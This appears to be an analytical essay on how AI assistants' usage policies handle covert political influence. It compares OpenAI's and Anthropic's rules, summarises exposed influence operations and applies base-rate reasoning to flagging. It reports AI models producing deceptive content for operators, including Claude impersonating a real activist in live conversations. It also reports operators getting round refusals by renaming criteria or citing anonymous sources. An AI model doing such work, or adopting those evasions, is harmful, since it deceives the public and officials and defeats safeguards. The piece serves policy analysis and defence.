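The constitution also tells Claude to take care not to damage the mechanisms that support good government and public discussion. A county's comment process is one of these. Because the instruction isn't a fixed rule, Claude has to weigh the harm that comments from 50 invented residents might do against the benefit of helping an organiser who has 50 real ones.

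### Persuasion and severe risk

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as a possible danger of the models themselves. Its Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities the company measures before releasing a model and the safeguards those abilities require. The first version, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models' ability to act autonomously. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasive writing as just inside the medium risk level.

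OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The revised framework focused on severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI decided that persuasion did not belong in that category. It said it would address persuasion through the Model Spec, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

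The evidence on elections partly supports this decision, and a lost rezoning vote is hard to compare with a biological weapon. But the experiments in which AI models beat elite debaters came later, and after the change, a model's greater persuasiveness would no longer trigger safeguards under the framework before release.

### The 50 letters under each set of rules

In the table's scenarios, the organiser's neighbours have corrected and signed their letters, and the letters name the group behind the campaign. The consultancy also has willing signers but hides its client, and the foreign operator has invented every resident. "Unclear" means the rules could reasonably be read either way.

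| Rules | Organiser | Consultancy | Foreign operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Allowed, unless this is lobbying | Forbidden, as lobbying or deceit | Forbidden, as deceit |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | Forbidden, as advocacy and lobbying | Forbidden, as advocacy and lobbying | Forbidden, also for fake personas |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Allowed if accurate | Forbidden, for misrepresenting the campaign's source | Forbidden, for fake personas |
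| Anthropic, November 2026 | Allowed if accurate | Forbidden, for hiding the sponsor | Forbidden, for fake personas |
| Google, December 2024 | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden, as deception |
| Meta's Llama 4, April 2025 | Allowed if not presented as human-written | Unclear | Forbidden, as deception |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2, July 2025 | Allowed | No relevant rule | No relevant rule |

Every company that restricts deception forbids the foreign operator's letters. OpenAI's help page lists "fake voter letters" and "fake comments" among its examples of forbidden campaign content. An operator in a country that Anthropic does not serve would break Anthropic's rules by using Claude at all, whatever the letters said.

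The rules differ more on the consultancy. Anthropic's now explicitly mention hidden sponsorship, while OpenAI would have to rely on its undefined ban on lobbying or its general ban on deceit. Google and Meta wrote their rules mostly to address false content and false identities, and the consultancy may use neither.

The companies' rules differ most on the organiser. Anthropic's 2024 rules treated the organiser as harshly as the consultancy, which is a good reason to think they were too broad. Under OpenAI's rules, the organiser's letters are probably allowed if the county board makes the decision. If the county holds a referendum, similar letters from the same 50 neighbours to voters might count as scaled campaigning, even though the neighbours would be no less honest.

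### Rules that depend on hidden facts

An assistant can apply some of these rules from the request alone, which is the main practical advantage of OpenAI's approach and of the targeting ban that Anthropic dropped. It can usually tell whether a text supports a candidate or ballot measure and whether the user wants one message or 20,000. If someone uploads a voter file and asks for a different message for each name, it can see the targeting too.

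Even OpenAI's approach depends on things the assistant cannot see. The assistant is allowed to write a speech for a person to deliver, but it cannot check that this will happen. The same words could go out as a recorded call to 20,000 homes. A user can also hide the scale of a campaign by asking for the messages one at a time.

Anthropic's current rules depend much more on hidden facts, and the assistant would write the same sentences whatever those facts were. A persona is fake if the resident doesn't exist. Whether a user is concealing a sponsor depends on who is paying and whether the published letter discloses it. A persona also breaks the rule only if the user invents it "in order to mislead", so a first-person letter for a novel or a classroom exercise is fine.

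Anthropic's rules are more accurate about what makes covert influence wrong, because they forbid the deception that would harm the board but allow honest campaigns that use AI. OpenAI's rules are easier to apply, but they stop some honest campaigns, and they still run into the problem of hidden facts when covert influence doesn't concern a candidate or a ballot. For example, the ban on scaled campaigning doesn't cover fake letters about a rezoning decision, so OpenAI, like Anthropic, has to work out who is real and who is paying.

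A usage policy can be useful even when the assistant cannot apply it. The company can use it to close an account once investigators find the evidence, and an honest consultancy can learn from it what to disclose. Rijo reports that Anthropic used to reserve the right to act if it learned that a user had broken the rules, and now may act if it only suspects this. The company has also added warnings and limits to its penalties, so it can respond with something milder than a ban when an organiser's prompts look like a consultancy's.

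## What exposed operations asked AI models to do

An assistant usually cannot tell whether the supposed speaker exists or who is paying, but covert operators sometimes reveal this in their requests. In one case, a user asked Claude for Kenyan political tweets in batches of exactly 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people, not a coordinated campaign. Someone who asks for 50 letters to a county board is making much the same request, but without the instruction to hide coordination.

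Most of what outsiders know about these requests comes from threat-intelligence reports, in which AI companies describe misuse they have found and stopped. Anthropic described nine influence operations in September 2026. OpenAI has exposed 30 in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators asked for comments and articles, but also for software, staff contracts and reports for their bosses.

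### Comments from invented citizens

Many of the Kenyan tweets praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed the opposition coalition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 election. The user had decided what the posts would say and often supplied drafts, which Claude reworded to sound more human.

An honest campaign might have made the same request, apart from the instruction about spontaneity. A party could ask for 50 posts praising its minister and send them to volunteers to adapt. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement and thinks the operation was entirely domestic. The same user also did commercial work, turning a promotion for retail brands into tweets that looked as if ordinary people had written them. Agencies in Kenya often pay local influencers to promote a message. If a real influencer posted one of the political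 tweets, the deception lay in hiding the payment and the coordination.

The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a similar business in the Philippines, in a case it calls Operation "High Five". Accounts linked to a marketing company asked ChatGPT for large numbers of short comments on Philippine politics, in English and Taglish (mixed Tagalog and English). The comments appeared under TikTok and Facebook posts, and OpenAI saw little sign that real people engaged with them. An assistant can tell almost nothing from a comment of a few words, so the number requested matters more than the wording.

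The China-linked accounts that posted about American data centers asked for comments and comic strips arguing that data centers were raising household electricity bills. OpenAI thinks the operators worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients included provincial governments. The operators based some comics on a legitimate regional newspaper's reporting about a power grid operator's auction prices, and the X accounts posted them beside links to real news stories. A sincere resident could have asked for any of these comics. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, told CyberScoop that the operation was "jumping onto the bandwagon of a genuine and pre-existing domestic debate".

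The operators revealed themselves through the personas they asked ChatGPT to adopt. These included ordinary Americans and Chinese immigrants in the United States, such as students, mothers, clerks and investors. The immigrant personas were supposed to urge a former Chinese police officer to talk about America's "dark side". In a second group of accounts, which requested cartoons about US tariffs, one user described the social media accounts it ran as a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with criticism.

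### Newsrooms, bylines and a research centre

Other operators wanted the credibility of journalists or researchers. The French advertising agency LKM Company published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on its roughly 70 invented news sites. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts posted comments to promote the articles.

Claude wrote some of these articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalists' work. The agency had the same story rewritten in opposite political directions for different audiences, and it added politics to stories that had none. A single request to rewrite a story for conservative readers would have looked like ordinary editing, since many honest publications have a slant. Anthropic concluded that the agency's positions depended on who was paying, which is an inference but fits the pattern of rewrites.

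The Malaysian election platform depended more on software than on text. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, and says its builders passed it off as a tool for countering disinformation. They used Claude to write programs for managing about a thousand fake X accounts and for targeting voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies through disputes over race, religion and royalty. They also ran a news site, Malaysia Pulse, which republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets without naming the sources. Any marketing firm might ask for a dashboard that counts likes and views, but this one had a setting with no honest use, which controlled how many artificial views each target should receive.

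In the Central African Republic, the Russian-speaking operator used Claude to manage a radio station's staff as well as to write its scripts. The requests included employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", and a scoring system for deciding which employees to keep. The operator also forged government documents. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, a Russian influence organisation that grew out of the Wagner mercenary group.

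In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed two more campaigns of this kind, one Iranian and one Russian. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US–Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that nearly 100 of the articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026.

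A freelancer with imperfect English would also ask for help polishing an article or writing a pitch. If the operators had used only one byline, their requests would have been hard to tell from those of a columnist with a pen name, but they used seven for one group of writers, which is much harder to explain. OpenAI thought the activity looked like a campaign for hire but could not identify who was behind it.

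The Russian operators did almost the reverse, hiring real researchers to work for a false employer. Their Social Research Center described itself as a platform for studying the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. A fake persona called Mia Clark hired, paid and directed the researchers, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026). OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many containing original research, and concluded that the researchers did not know they were working for Russians. An assistant helping one of those researchers edit an article could not have learned of the Russian connection from them.

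### Writing to the boss

Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's finding that the Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign content. The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, said in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that the operators were using AI to save themselves work, as many people do, "but in this case it helped get them caught".

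A user linked to Chinese law enforcement made the same mistake. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), this person asked ChatGPT to plan a covert operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user also asked for help editing status reports on "cyber special operations." The reports described at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and tactics that included forging documents and impersonating American officials.

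Helping to edit a status report helps the organisation run, but a rule about persuasive content would not cover it because the editing puts nothing false before the public. The report can also reveal a great deal, because people who hide their work from an audience often describe it plainly to a superior. Those descriptions are not always true. The Russian operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned against taking their claims at face value.

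### Exiles and ghostwriters

The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK) is an exiled group that opposes the Iranian government. Its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, has its own media outlets. Anthropic linked both organisations to a group of users who had Claude produce Persian material promoting the ten-point plan of the council's president, Maryam Rajavi. Arguing for that plan is advocacy, as is attacking the government or the monarchists, the MEK's rivals in the opposition. Supporters inside Iran also have a much stronger reason than most campaigners to hide their identities.

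The users did more than conceal names. One had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told it in Persian that it was now that person, and used it to hold live conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. Even if the activist had agreed, the contacts could have told strangers things they meant only for a friend. The users also compiled profiles of people inside Iran, including their political alignment and arrest history. These profiles would endanger those people if the government obtained them.

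Some of the users' other methods were closer to ordinary campaigning. They made videos of AI-generated speakers posing as average Iranians, and they avoided naming the MEK in their early Instagram posts to look unaffiliated. A group can leave its name off a post without lying, especially where membership is a crime. The invented speakers are harder to defend, because the videos presented these views as those of ordinary Iranians. At least four of the people involved worked for the council's official media, but Anthropic could not verify how much control the leadership had.

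In another case, a user had Claude ghostwrite testimony about the war in Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic linked the user with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Charities and law firms often help witnesses prepare statements, but this user specified that neither speech should mention the UAE, whose conduct in Sudan UN experts had criticised. The council would have relied on the testimony believing that it came from independent local witnesses.

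### What the models refused

Most of the refusals that the companies describe involved requests to target identifiable people, as in the plan against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused the data center operators' request for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. Claude refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, which the operator wanted so that security forces would act against them. In the Malaysian case, Claude refused after identifying a dossier on an opposition politician as material for political defamation.

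The models deceived an audience much more readily when no particular person was the victim. ChatGPT wrote comments for the fictitious Americans, and Claude wrote the Kenyan tweets even though the user had said that the tweets should not look coordinated. This is not surprising, because praise for an energy minister looks harmless next to an accusation that could get somebody arrested. But a model can therefore refuse an influence operation's worst requests and still do most of the operation's routine work.

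Operators usually found a way around a refusal. In the Central African Republic, the operator switched to attributing claims to anonymous sources. When Claude pointed out that the scoring system for employees gave weight to their politics, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scores. Later status reports that OpenAI saw suggested that the operation against Japan's prime minister had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

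These outcomes probably make refusals look less effective than they are. Someone who asks for 50 fake residents, gets a refusal and gives up will rarely leave enough activity for investigators to write about, so the reports mostly describe operators who persisted.

### Where the warning signs appeared

Some signs were visible in a single request, such as the Kenyan user's demand that the content appear spontaneous and the instruction, in OpenAI's August 2026 Russian case, to remove linguistic traces of the writer's nationality. An operator can also reveal the purpose in a file. The UAE-linked user attached standing instructions to hundreds of sessions that described the work as "a coordinated transatlantic and regional operation" against the Muslim Brotherhood. Three Iranian state-aligned users took care to hide their location when they registered, but named their institutions in conversation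 and produced documents with official branding.

An assistant can also see what language a prompt is written in, but language alone is a poor sign of covert influence. A Chinese immigrant in Ohio may find it easier to explain in Chinese what an English letter to the county should say. The data center operators also wrote their prompts in Chinese but, unlike that immigrant, they asked ChatGPT to pretend to be a series of other people.

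Other signs emerged only over several exchanges. A user working for Russian state media asked Claude for claims, which it marked as unverified, then told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. Together, these requests show that the user knew the claims were unconfirmed and wanted readers to think otherwise, though either alone might come from an ordinary editor. It also takes more than one request to see that someone is rewriting a refused request in milder words or asking for one story with opposite slants. A model would miss these signs if an automated system like the French agency's, which required every article in the same fixed format, sent each request separately.

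Many of the remaining clues were outside the conversation. Investigators could see that the operator in Bangladesh was rotating through 29 accounts, and they could search social media for the finished text to see who had posted it. Anthropic credits outside tips in two of its nine cases. All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that investigates Russian influence, pointed the company to the radio operation, and OpenAI passed on the lead that uncovered the Kenyan one. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that Anthropic's published findings allowed OpenAI to recognise an actor it had already banned.

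Some of the outside evidence is impossible for a model to infer from a prompt. For example, according to Lautman, All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that Politology had paid for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions.

Invented speakers were easier to spot than hidden clients, because a user can request an article without mentioning a client. Even with the French agency's prompts, accounts and websites, Anthropic's investigators could not confirm who its customers were.

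### How far the operations spread

The companies measure an operation's spread with the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020, before joining OpenAI. The scale has six categories, based on whether content moves between platforms and whether anyone outside the operation passes it on.

| Category | What has happened | Exposed operations |
|---|---|---|
| One | Content stays in one community on one platform | Kenyan tweets; China-linked posts on data centers and tariffs |
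| Two | Content is on several platforms but does not spread, or spreads to new communities on one platform | French news sites; Malaysian platform; MEK-linked accounts; Iranian social media comments |
| Three | Content reaches real communities on several platforms | Fake institute in Israel; Bangladeshi false news; UAE-linked accounts; Iranian state institutions |
| Four | Media outlets beyond social networks carry it | Central African radio; articles by Iran's invented journalists |
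| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | Russian operation in Latin America |
| Six | It leads to a policy response, violence or another concrete action | None of these |

Most of the operations reached few real people. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* reported that none of the first five operations OpenAI exposed, in May 2024, scored above Category Two. Anthropic saw little engagement with the French agency's thousands of articles. OpenAI put the fake institute in Israel at the lower end of Category Three, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

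The exceptions mostly involved outlets that already had an audience. The Central African operator had a daily slot on FM radio. One publication that accepted articles from Iran's invented journalists had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The same operators' social media comments attracted hardly any attention. In an earlier case, OpenAI found that a likely Chinese actor had placed articles in mainstream news outlets in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador. At least one of the articles was marked "sponsored". OpenAI now says operations that get into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts.

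There is some evidence that distribution mattered more than the writing. OpenAI compared social media posts that ChatGPT had produced in the same batch for accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network. Some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and much of the difference seemed to come from how popular the posting account was. The operators chose which account posted what, so this was not an experiment, but it is consistent with the experimental finding that a persuasive message achieves little if nobody pays attention to it.

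The only Category Five rating went to a hoax in Peru. The Russian operators claimed that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Lima, posing as the regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After the story reached the Polish press, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from the country, according to NPR.

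The articles and the politician's response are real, so the rating is not based only on the operators' boasts. The evidence that their email caused the school event is weaker, because it comes largely from internal reports that OpenAI considers unreliable. The rating also covers the whole operation, and the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write about the campaign afterwards, so the rating does not show that text from ChatGPT reached a member of the European Parliament.

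The scale measures how far content spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind. Anthropic says the Kenyan tweets failed to reach or influence any real people, but their lack of likes and shares does not prove that nobody read them. The scale fits letters to a county board particularly badly. They could change the board's vote, which would put them in Category Six, without seeming to spread.

Ratings also depend on judgement. In October 2024, OpenAI placed an operation called Stop News in Category Three, largely because of its apparent "information partnerships" with other organisations. When OpenAI (2025) reviewed the operation again, the main X account for one of Stop News's African brands had 172 followers, and the account's most successful post had four retweets. OpenAI's report on the data center and tariff campaigns gives a single rating of One, while CyberScoop reported ratings of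 One and Two.

### What the published cases leave out

The companies decide which cases to publish. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones and that they are not typical misuse. A list chosen this way shows what operators can do with a model, but not how often they do it. It probably includes too many elaborate schemes and too few simple requests, such as one for ten fake comments about a zoning decision.

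It also leaves out operators who were never caught, and many of those in the reports were careless, uploading their own plans or naming their employers. The finding that most operations reach few people has the same weakness. Anthropic stopped several before they could build an audience, and successful operations may be better at hiding.

Some covert uses of AI have come to light without any company's help. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* began with an email to an advocacy group from "Michael Chen", supposedly a reporter for a news site that attacked critics of the AI industry. The writer could find no such reporter. The article says that the site appears to have links to a consulting firm central to OpenAI's political operation. Those links are the article's own conclusion, but OpenAI is not a neutral party in a case like this, or in one about data centers,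 so readers would reasonably hesitate to rely on it alone to investigate.

Outsiders can rarely check who was behind an operation, and sometimes the AI company can't tell either. OpenAI found that the Russians in Latin America had claimed credit for work previously tied to Politology and had repeatedly asked ChatGPT about the organisation, but it could not establish whether they belonged to it. Someone outside Politology who was curious about it, or wanted credit for its work, might have done the same.

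The organisations involved may also dispute the findings. The fake institute in Israel issued an angry statement after Le Monde covered OpenAI's report. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* points out that no named person signed the statement and that it did not address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner. The public evidence supports OpenAI here, because anyone can compare the institute's articles with the originals, but few of the other cases can be checked so easily.

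Readers may find it hard to tell whether the ghostwritten testimony was delivered. In its list of trends, Anthropic refers to testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". In its account of the UAE case, however, it describes delivery only as the goal and says it cannot confirm whether any of the testimony reached its intended audience.

Finally, the reports describe banned accounts, not honest customers who behaved similarly. A trade union might ask for 50 varied posts for its members. An Iranian exile might connect through a VPN, write prompts in Persian and publish in English under a pen name. A small agency might promote both a supermarket and a candidate. The companies have not published how many such accounts they investigated and cleared, or how many they banned by mistake. A behavior found in every exposed operation could still be more common among legitimate users,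 so without those figures, Anthropic's nine cases cannot show how much suspicion it deserves.

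## Judging a request when the sender is unknown

When an assistant answers the request for 50 letters, its reply works as a policy for everyone who sends the same words in the same setting. The same model answers all of them, so the organiser, the consultancy and the foreign operator get much the same reply, though the wording varies a little because models pick words partly at random.

A human ghostwriter who misjudges a client misleads one board, and the next ghostwriter may judge better. Anthropic points out in Claude's constitution that all copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), so the copies' choices are correlated and a consistent mistake compounds. If Claude wrongly turns away one organiser, it is probably turning away similar organisers in other counties.

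### Imagining everyone who might ask

Claude usually can't verify who is writing, so Anthropic suggests that it imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a message in a given context and ask which way of responding would be best overall. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the help. Others are fine to help with even if most senders have bad intentions, because the harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

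If 1,000 people each asked for 50 letters to the county board, with every letter in the voice of a different resident, some would be organisers with neighbours ready to sign. Others would hope to find signers once they had something to show them. A few would mean to send the letters under their neighbours' names without asking, and might not see much wrong with that. One might be a teacher who wants material for a mock hearing, and another a county clerk who wants test data for software that detects fake comments. The consultancy and the foreign operator would be among the 1,000 too, but the fact that they come easily to mind doesn't mean they are common.

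Small changes in a request's wording change who is likely to send it. More organisers would send "Write a letter my neighbours can adapt". Most of them, and probably the teacher, would not add "make sure nobody can tell that one person wrote them".

The exercise helps correct the tendency to judge a request by its most alarming possible sender. But it relies on guesswork, and a model that has read a lot about Russian troll farms may overestimate how many senders work for them. Usage data can be used to partly check these guesses.

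### How common misuse appears to be

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reports that they were a random sample of US conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app, from September 21 to 27. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules made up about 0.002%.

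Both of the smaller figures are shares of all conversations, not just political ones. They correspond to about 1,275 election conversations and five violations. If all five violations were in election conversations, the base rate (the share of such requests from people with a harmful purpose) was about 1 in 255.

With only five cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 110 to 1 in 790. EconoTimes notes that another figure from the analysis, 0.01% for voting recommendation requests, was the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. If the 0.002% is also an upper end, the sample may have contained a single violation.

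The rate also varies with how close the election is. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share. If violations had stayed at 0.002% of all conversations, they would have made up fewer than 1 in 2,500 election conversations that day. Violations may well have risen too, though Anthropic says misuse remained rare.

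What counts as a violation also depends on the rules at the time. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide that year, and says the violations found in US election conversations were mainly political campaigning. Anthropic now allows open campaigning, so many of the people behind those violations might be ordinary customers today. The September 2026 sample also predates the current policy. Anthropic then banned tailoring campaign messages to individual voters, so even one of the five violations could have been honest.

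### Why most warnings can be wrong

Suppose a company has an automatic check that flags suspicious requests. How far it should trust a flag depends on how often the check flags harmful requests, how often it flags legitimate ones, and how common harmful requests were to begin with. Bayes' rule combines the three. With H for a harmful request, L for a legitimate one and F for a flag, it is:

P(H | F) = P(F | H) × P(H) / [P(F | H) × P(H) + P(F | L) × P(L)]

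The vertical bar means "given", so P(H | F) is the probability that a request is harmful given that the check has flagged it.

If 1,000 of 255,000 election conversations are harmful, a check that catches 90% of them flags 900. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 254,000, that adds 2,540 mistakes, and only about 26% of the 3,440 flags are right. Cutting the rate of wrong flags to 0.1% leaves 254 mistakes, and about 78% of the flags are then right.

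The same check looks very different at other base rates:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Flags that are right, with 1% wrongly flagged | Flags that are right, with 0.1% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 25 | 79% | 97% |
| 1 in 255 | 26% | 78% |
| 1 in 2,550 | 3% | 26% |

The top row matches the even mix of harmful and legitimate prompts in Anthropic's election tests. That mix is a sensible way to measure the two kinds of error, but the proportion of refusals that are correct in such a test is a poor guide to the proportion in ordinary use. The test is also too small to distinguish the 26% case from the 78% case, because a model could answer all 300 legitimate prompts properly and still have a true error rate of almost 1%.

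Whether 26% is good enough depends on what happens after a conversation is flagged. If an investigator reviews it, checking nearly three honest people for every dishonest one may be worthwhile. If the assistant refuses instead, those honest people lose its help.

### What the count leaves out

The true rate of misuse is probably higher than the detected rate. A reviewer or classifier that reads the conversation will pass a consultancy's letters if they don't mention the hidden client. The sample also covered the consumer app, while some of the operations Anthropic exposed called Claude directly from their own software. OpenAI has found that threat actors usually combine AI with websites and social media accounts and seldom use just one platform, so the evidence that would expose them is often outside the conversation.

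A labelling tool can also flag violations that did not occur. If it wrongly flagged one conversation in 50,000, it would produce five false violations in a sample of this size.

A larger problem is that the 1 in 255 rate covers all election conversations, not just requests for persuasive text. Most people with election questions wanted information, such as how to register. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's usage data, also found that people wanted information rather than recommendations. Asking where to vote doesn't serve an influence operation, so misuse must be more common among requests for persuasive text. If those requests made up a tenth of election conversations and accounted for all the violations, their violation rate would be about 1 in 25.

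That may improve the reliability of flags less than it seems to, because a check is most likely to misjudge persuasive requests. If all 2,540 mistakes fell among them, the check would still be right only 26% of the time. The 50 letters concern rezoning, not an election, so none of these figures measures how often people who ask for such letters have a harmful purpose.

Misuse can look even rarer when counted by account instead of by conversation. A reader of Free Systems objected that the share of conversations is a poor proxy for the number of people, because one user may start many conversations on the same topic. Covert operators can start especially many. Suppose the 1,000 harmful conversations came from 20 accounts with 50 each, and the other 254,000 came from 127,000 accounts with two each. Only about 1 account in 6,350 would then be harmful.

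Yet those 20 accounts would be easier to find. Each would collect about 45 flags, while a person with two conversations could not collect more than two. An honest campaigner with 50 conversations would average half a flag if the check made its mistakes at random. But the mistakes wouldn't be random, because an organiser whose ordinary work resembles an operation will trip the same check week after week. An operator can also spread the work over many accounts, as the one in Bangladesh did with 29, but repeated flags are still much better evidence than one flag.

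### What the request itself can show

A feature of a request is evidence of covert influence to the extent that covert operators are more likely than honest users to produce it. The check in the example is 90 times as likely to flag a harmful request as a legitimate one, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 90. Nobody has published figures like this for particular features, but an assistant can still separate features that are part of a deception from those that only tend to accompany one.

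**Invented people** are part of the deception. If someone asks for a letter from a retired nurse who doesn't exist, and plans to send it to the board as a real resident's, the assistant can see the problem without knowing how often such requests are deceptive. The request is innocent only if the audience will know the nurse is invented, as at the teacher's mock hearing, or if the nurse turns out to be a real neighbour who will check the draft.

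Operators also can't easily remove this signal, because they have to get the invented residents from somewhere, even if they ask for the biographies in one conversation and the letters in another. But anyone can leave out "make it look spontaneous" once people learn that the phrase leads to a refusal. Checking for such phrases mostly catches careless operators, and will probably catch fewer of them over time.

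**Instructions to hide a sponsor** are nearly as direct. The operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates ran about 300 inauthentic influencer accounts and, in its internal reporting, described their "independence" as its "greatest strategic asset". An instruction such as "don't mention that the developer is paying" usually serves the same purpose, unless the developer's name is already on the letterhead. Silence about a sponsor isn't suspicious in itself, since almost nobody who asks for a letter says who is paying for it, usually because nobody is.

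**Opposite positions for different audiences** are weaker evidence of covert influence than they may seem. A debate coach needs both sides, a campaign has to practise answering its opponent's arguments, and a copywriter may have clients in both parties. The practice becomes deceptive when one speaker professes both positions to different people, or when one writer supplies two outlets that readers take to be independent. An assistant should therefore give more weight to whose names will appear on the articles than to whether the articles disagree.

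**A connection to posting tools** only correlates with deception. The user behind the Kenyan tweets had Claude package some batches with a button that copied all of them, and the operator in Bangladesh had a script that scheduled YouTube videos a month ahead. Any marketing department might want either. A posting tool suggests that someone intends to publish the text, which makes the teacher a less likely sender, but it doesn't separate the organiser from the operator. The accounts it posts to can, since it's ordinary to post to one account in a group's own name, but posting to 300 accounts that pose as strangers is part of the deception.

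The volume of content requested deserves little weight unless the request also calls for many separate voices. An assistant also should not treat volume as independent of the other signals. If a large batch and a posting tool each make covert influence three times as likely, the two together make it close to three times as likely, not nine. Nearly every large campaign uses posting tools, so an assistant that already knows about the volume learns almost nothing from the tool.

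### Why political viewpoint should not count

The influence operations that Anthropic and OpenAI exposed took many political sides. A covert operator who wants to blend in will express opinions that many people sincerely hold, so those opinions are poor evidence of whether a sender is sincere.

A particular view might still slightly predict, for a time, that a user is an operator. If operators were three times as likely as other users to oppose data centers, the chance that someone opposing them was an operator would rise from 1 in 255 to about 1 in 86. An assistant that became more suspicious of those users would treat about 85 honest people worse for their opinion for every operator it inconvenienced.

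It would also do this to everyone on one side of the argument at once, since its replies work as a policy. That could distort the debate more than the operation did. An operator who disliked a cause could even exploit the rule by flooding an assistant with clumsy requests in favour of it, making it harder for the cause's real supporters to get help.

Ignoring a request's viewpoint reduces accuracy only slightly, because the stronger signals do not depend on it. For example, a message from an invented nurse deceives the board whether it supports or opposes the data center.

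### Whether it helps to ask

An assistant that doesn't know a user's purpose can ask, but the user may lie. How much a question helps depends on how differently honest and dishonest users would answer it.

Suppose 10% of the people who ask for the 50 letters have a covert purpose, and the assistant asks whether the neighbours have agreed to sign. If 95% of honest users and 90% of covert ones say yes, a yes only lowers the chance of a covert purpose from 10% to about 9.5%. A no raises it to about 18%, so most of the people who say no are still honest, perhaps organisers who haven't asked the neighbours yet. On these numbers, the question intrudes on everyone and reveals very little, so OpenAI's rule against asking about intent to decide whether to refuse seems right.

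Information that users volunteer can be stronger evidence, particularly when it counts against them. Few people falsely claim to work for a propaganda office, whereas the Iranian state-aligned users that Anthropic banned repeatedly named their institutions. Anthropic accordingly tells Claude that clear ill intent can be a reason to refuse something it would otherwise do. The easier a favourable claim is to fake, the less weight it deserves. In the constitution's example, Claude can speak more freely about maximum medication doses when it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, while remembering that people pose as doctors to get round its safeguards.

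If the consultancy falsely says that it has no client, most of the blame shifts to the consultancy, but the board is just as misled. Somebody choosing a policy for all 1,000 senders knows that some will lie, so they have to count the harm from those lies, whoever is to blame. The lie matters more afterwards, when it gives the company a clear reason to close the consultancy's account.

Some questions are also worth asking because the answers change what the assistant writes, such as which group's name should go on the letters or what each neighbour said about the site. An organiser can answer easily and gets better letters as a result. The consultancy can still lie, but its lie then has to appear in the letters. A county clerk can look up a made-up residents' association named on 50 letters, whereas the board can't check a private assurance to the assistant that the campaign is legitimate.

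The foreign operator could still invent the neighbours' notes, which takes some extra work, though perhaps not enough to stop anyone determined.

### Checking who the requester is

A company could instead verify its users. Anthropic already does this in biology, through a programme that gives life-science professionals access to models with more permissive safeguards. A similar programme for politics might check that a campaign committee or charity is registered and then let it draft in bulk with fewer restrictions.

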